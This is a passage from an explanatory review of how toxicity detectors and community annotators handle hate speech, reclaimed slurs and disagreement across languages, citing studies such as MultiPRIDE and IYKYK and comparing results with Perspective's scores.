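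A partial solution is to share the principle and let local speakers interpret it. For example, the principle might be that nobody should face abuse for their ethnicity, and Urdu speakers would decide which expressions count as abuse in Urdu. The Singapore study offers some support for this approach. It found that people expressing hate in different languages appealed to similar moral values, even when they attacked different groups. On a scale from 0 (no difference between the languages) to 1, the moral values differed by only 0.08, while the groups differed by 0.25.

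Interpreting the principle locally can resolve disagreements about words, but not about who deserves protection. If most speakers of a language think gay people don't deserve it, developers must either abandon the principle or overrule those speakers. Overruling them is easier to justify for abuse of ordinary people than for mockery of a king or president, because the powerful have other ways to defend themselves.

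### What the middle positions can do

One compromise is to give the detector a written policy, so that each community can use its own definition of toxicity. The small test on Singlish suggests that language models can follow a local definition. There is less evidence that this reduces the suppression of legitimate speech in practice. Hartmann and colleagues warn that it merely lets whoever writes the policy choose the definition. For example, a forum's majority can write a policy that ignores its minorities.

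If a policy permits reclaimed slurs only among members of the group, the detector also needs information about who is speaking, which the policy can't supply. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which nineteen teams built systems to recognise reclaimed slurs about LGBTQ+ people in Italian, Spanish and English. One task used only the posts, and another added the posters' biographies. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), by one of the teams, identifies the shortage of reclaimed examples and the differences between cultures as obstacles. Biographies may help, but they can't protect people who keep their sexuality private.

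Scores could also show how much annotators disagree. This is one of Hartmann and colleagues' requirements for a successor to Perspective, and Sap and colleagues recommend predicting the spread of ratings. Neither has tested whether this leads to better moderation decisions. A moderator could see from a score of 0.5 that a post is contested, but not whether individuals disagree at random or one group unanimously objects. In the earlier example of abuse that only 10% of annotators recognise, the score would be 0.1, and most moderators would ignore it. They would see the problem only if the score were broken down by group, which requires personal information about the annotators.

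Developers can instead ask members of the affected community to label the text. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how far such labels can be trusted. They recruited 21 people through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers. For each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women, members of the targeted group labelled 100 posts. They said whether they would want a model to report each post, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming the opposite.

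Agreement among annotators was low for all three slurs. When they assumed that the author belonged to the group, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20. Interviews suggested that personal history explained part of the disagreement. The results show that members of the same group don't always share a view, but the sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, so it can't establish how much each community disagrees.

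Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's scores for identity attacks. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective's scores were thus closer to how annotators judged the posts when an outsider had written them. The two gaps were almost equal for the slur against gay people, and the pattern reversed slightly for the one against women, so the finding comes mainly from one word. Another post, about smoking 20 cigarettes, used a British slang word for them that is also a slur. Perspective's score for it was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it.

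Annotators can also discuss their disagreements before the labels are final. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that consulting annotators helped them understand one another's interpretations. Another approach is to ask annotators whether other people might take offence. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a study of offensive gestures, did this with people in 18 world regions and told them to consider minority perspectives. This gives a minority some weight even when none of its members are among the annotators, but it relies on other people's guesses about what the minority would find offensive.
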